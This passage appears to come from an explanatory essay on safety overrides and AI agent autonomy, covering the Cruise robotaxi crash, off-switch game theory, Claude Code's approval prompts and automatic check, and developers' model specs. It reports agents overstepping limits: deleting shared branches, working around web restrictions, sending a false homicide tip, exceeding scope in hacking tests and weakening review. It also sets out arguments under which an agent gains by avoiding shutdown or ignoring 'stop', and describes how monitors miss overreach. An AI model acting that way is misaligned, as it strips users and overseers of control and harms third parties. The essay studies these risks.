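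A switch can also alternate repeatedly between controllers if the primary controller heads for the boundary each time it regains control. The designer can keep the backup in charge until the machine is well inside the boundary, but this makes every needless override last longer. In a robot, a longer override only delays the work, but in an F-16 the pilot is the primary controller, so it keeps a person from flying the aircraft.

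Passing safety checks also does not establish that a system can finish its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mainly check for dangers such as collisions or leaving the drivable area. A vehicle can pass every such check while using up the time or energy it needs to finish its route.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

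A machine can detect an anomaly correctly and still respond badly because it misjudges what has happened. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which hit her at about 19 miles per hour.

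Cruise (2024) later filed an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, with the California Public Utilities Commission. It found that the taxi's collision detector registered the impact. The software then estimated where the impact had occurred from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before it. At that moment, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car, but she was in front of it.

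Because of that mistake, the car did not make the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. It tried to pull over to the outermost lane, as it was supposed to do after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept it from recognizing this. The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then drove on with the pedestrian underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

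A cruder check stopped the car. Her body was resisting the car's motion, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. About six seconds after the impact, this mismatch put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Neither the wheel check nor the collision detector identified a person under the car. The wheel check worked better because stopping was the right response to almost anything that could have caused the mismatch.

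Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, the software's predictions were consistent with a collision between her and the Nissan, but it checked only whether either would cross the taxi's path, not whether they would hit each other.

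When a diagnosis is uncertain, the machine can choose a response that is acceptable under every likely diagnosis. Suppose staying in a traffic lane does 1 unit of harm, and driving off with someone underneath does 1,000. The car should then move only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. If it has just hit someone and lost track of her, it can't establish that the probability is that low.

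Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from its remote assistants before moving. His shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that waiting for them could have avoided the dragging. They were well placed to correct the diagnosis, because a video sent within seconds showed the pedestrian on the bonnet, but the car was already pulling over when they connected to it. Cruise changed the software and recalled it in November 2023.

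## Stopping, asking and continuing in AI agents

A language model that can run commands, edit files or operate a website is usually called an AI agent. Agents often run into small problems, such as a failed login or a file that isn't where the instructions say it is. An agent can then pause and ask the user, continue within its permissions, or do something the user never authorised.

Continuing increases the agent's autonomy, often without any struggle over the controls. The agent makes a decision that belonged to the user, who may only find out afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from incidents with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A user asked it to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on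 his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness or honest mistakes, and reports that it doesn't currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study why a machine pursuing a goal would let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. Its objective is to maximize the value to the human, but it is uncertain what U is. It can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

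Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete some old files. It estimates an 80% chance that deleting them will help the user, which is worth 10, and a 20% chance that it will destroy something she needs, which is worth −30.

- Deleting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because a rational user who knows what she needs allows the good deletions and stops the bad ones.

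The agent therefore gains 6 by leaving the decision to her. In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

Δ = min { P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is what the agent would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so an agent that serves a rational human never loses by waiting. It gains because her answer carries information about U. The agent would have no reason to keep a switch that went off at random, since that would tell it nothing about U.

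The model includes no penalty for waiting. If a long delay carried a penalty of more than 6, the agent would do better to delete the files. The office assistants had the same problem with absent users.

### When the person can be wrong

If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 14e, which beats deleting at once only if e is below about 0.43. The agent can tolerate this much human error only because it is so unsure. If it put the chance of a helpful deletion at 98%, acting at once would be worth 9.2 and waiting 9.8 − 10.4e, so an error rate of 6% would be enough to remove the incentive to ask. If it were completely certain, it would defer only to a user who never made mistakes.

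An AI agent sometimes should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Strict obedience can leave even a competent adult worse off. Suppose the 98% estimate is right, the user errs 10% of the time, and she answers "stop". By Bayes' rule there is still an 84% chance that the deletion would help her, and going ahead is worth 3.8 on average, which an agent that always obeys gives up. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) proved that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want and acts on it can do better than one that follows their literal orders.

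However, this reasoning also justifies ignoring the word "stop", and it depends entirely on the agent's own estimate. If the true chance of a helpful deletion is 90% and the agent estimates 98%, an agent that ignores "stop" loses 1.8 per request on average instead of gaining the expected 0.44. Milli and colleagues also found that a robot performs worse when it has the wrong model of what people care about or how rational they are, and they favoured erring on the side of obedience.

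Errors in the agent's model of the person can have the same effect before the agent asks. With the 98% estimate, an agent that assumes a 10% human error rate will bypass a user whose real rate is 2%. Uncertainty protects against this. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human has limited rationality, a machine can keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points to the opposite risk, that a machine that is too uncertain will ask too often to be of much use.

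### When the agent knows something the person does not

The original game assumes the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that even an agent helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that the agent has found an exact copy of the files elsewhere, which makes deleting them safe. If it hasn't, deletion is safe only if the project has ended. There is a 50% chance of that too, and only the user knows whether it has. The approval prompt shows only the file names. A safe deletion is again worth 10 and a harmful one −30.

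If the agent always asks, the user approves when the project has ended. If the project is still running, she can't tell whether a copy exists, and approving would be worth (10 − 30) / 2 = −10, so she refuses. Always asking is worth 5 on average. If the agent deletes without asking whenever it has found a copy, and asks only when it hasn't, the average rises to 7.5. Nobody in the example is irrational or has bad intentions.

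Mentioning the copy in the prompt would fix this, and asking every time would then also be worth 7.5. More communication never lowers the best result the person and the agent can reach together, but Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make the agent defer less than it would with none. In practice, a mistaken agent can also write a persuasive explanation.

### How people use their right to approve

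Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve each step.

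The longest stretches of unattended work are growing. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted nearly 25 minutes or more, and by early January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. The median turn was still about 45 seconds.

Claude Code also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) and less often to get approval before acting (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude classified the reasons for both, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

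Approval prompts are less effective than their number suggests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of them. That rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented, so they do object when the question seems worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

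A controlled study gives better evidence of how reliable the approvals are. Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

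The testers behaved quite differently from the fallible person modeled by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who errs mainly when little is at stake. In the file example, if a user approves 97% of the helpful deletions and 86.4% of the harmful ones, asking is worth about 2.6, only slightly more than the 2 from deleting at once. By the fiftieth prompt, the difference has almost disappeared. The testers weren't risking their own work, so they may have been less careful than a real owner, though a real owner has also clicked through far more prompts.

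### An automatic check in place of the person

In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second model approves or blocks each risky action. This mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Reading files and editing within the project need no check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter that tends to block. Anything it flags then goes to a slower check that reconsiders the action with written reasoning.

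The second check blocks fewer harmless actions but lets more overreach through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases of overreach, it raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second check could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

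To keep the agent's explanations from swaying the check toward approval, Anthropic removes them and gives the check only the user's messages and the proposed actions. This brings back the problem of private information, because the check can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to hand the decision to the user. If no user is present, the program ends. This limit on repetition serves the same purpose as the one Boeing added to MCAS after the crashes. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about five in six blocks would be false at these error rates. That would be intolerable in an aircraft system that seized the controls, but it is tolerable here because most false alarms only make the agent retry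 once.

The check is designed to always withhold approval for a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Even this strictest rule restricts only the agent, because the user can still leave auto mode or run the command himself.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a tired human reviewer to the automatic check would have helped very little. If the testers and auto mode had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

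Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so differences in the users and their work may explain some of the gap. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

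In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an independent study for the non-profit research lab Transluce, Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge how often agents overstepped in 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the public sessions, for instance by adding unapproved code to the main version of a project. The rate was 0.0% in Transluce's own sessions. The difference suggests that the rate depends a good deal on who uses the agent and how.

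### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. It ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

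Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude sent a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general. Claude followed the letter of its instructions but still did something any sensible person would have known to avoid.

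The police said that the tip, dated 18 July, had been flagged as spam and gone no further, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that all the cases had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House, notified the agencies, and switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

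According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested its hacking ability, and it affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than some earlier ones. In September, Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes tried to stop the task in other hacking exercises that reached real systems. But when researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and attacked anyway.

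### What developers ask of a model that disagrees

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave; OpenAI's is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, says that models should use good judgement in situations the instructions don't address, within the limits of human intent and oversight.

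Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model may not use its inferences about what people want as grounds for acting against what they have decided. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows with long quotations that a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but may not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI. The model should flag its disagreements, support correction and shutdown, and not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task.

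OpenAI defends this by saying that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives the model somewhat more room to refuse. Claude may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would. It should not use deception or sabotage, or resist being shut down. Both companies therefore let a model reduce its own autonomy when it thinks its instructions are wrong, but do not let it take the decision away from the people in charge.

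OpenAI's Spec and the constitution are also both meant to keep a model from treating a real situation as an exercise. Under OpenAI's Spec, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise. The constitution describes it as prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

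These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the October cases show how far the models' behavior can fall short of that. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports.

### Whether an agent should intervene in an emergency

Auto GCAS already does in aircraft what these rules forbid, taking the controls from a pilot without asking. It does so only to escape one calculable danger, using one well-tested manoeuvre.

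An agent's emergencies are rarely so well defined, but they can be real. Suppose an agent is updating a company's website overnight and finds that the new version exposes customers' records. Nobody answers its messages. The rules allow it to stop work, but that would leave the records exposed. Taking the site offline would end the leak, but the owner has told the agent never to do that. A human engineer would probably take the site down anyway and explain in the morning, and most owners would thank her. Several of the conditions for a justified override are met, because the harm grows by the minute, the action is easy to reverse, and the agent's warnings have gone unanswered.

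Reliable detection is the hardest requirement to meet. Such emergencies are rare, so even an agent that seldom raised a false alarm would probably intervene needlessly far more often than it helped. The agent also relies mostly on text, which an attacker can write. A forged report of a data leak could make it shut down a healthy website, whereas nobody can forge the mountain that triggers an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Because thousands of companies run copies of the same model, one misleading message could cause the same mistake in all of them.

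Testing can't settle the matter for AI agents as it did for the F-16, because showing that needless interventions are rare enough would take a very large number of trials without an error, and developers replace their models every few months. A model may also behave differently in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, rightly or wrongly, changed the results substantially. A gap in this direction is reassuring, but it still means that a test score doesn't measure what the agent will do at work.

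This is a strong case against giving agents a general licence to intervene, but a much weaker one against a narrow permission modelled on Auto GCAS. The website's owner could decide beforehand that if a separate monitoring program detects customer records on a public page, the agent may take the site offline, must alert the engineer on call, and may do nothing else. The trigger would no longer depend on the agent's interpretation of events, testers could try the response many times, and the engineer could reverse it in a minute. Taking the site offline would also no longer be an override, because the owner would have authorised it.

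Such permissions can't cover an emergency that nobody foresaw. In such an emergency, the published rules let the agent only warn, refuse or stop, and this will eventually allow harm that the agent could have prevented.
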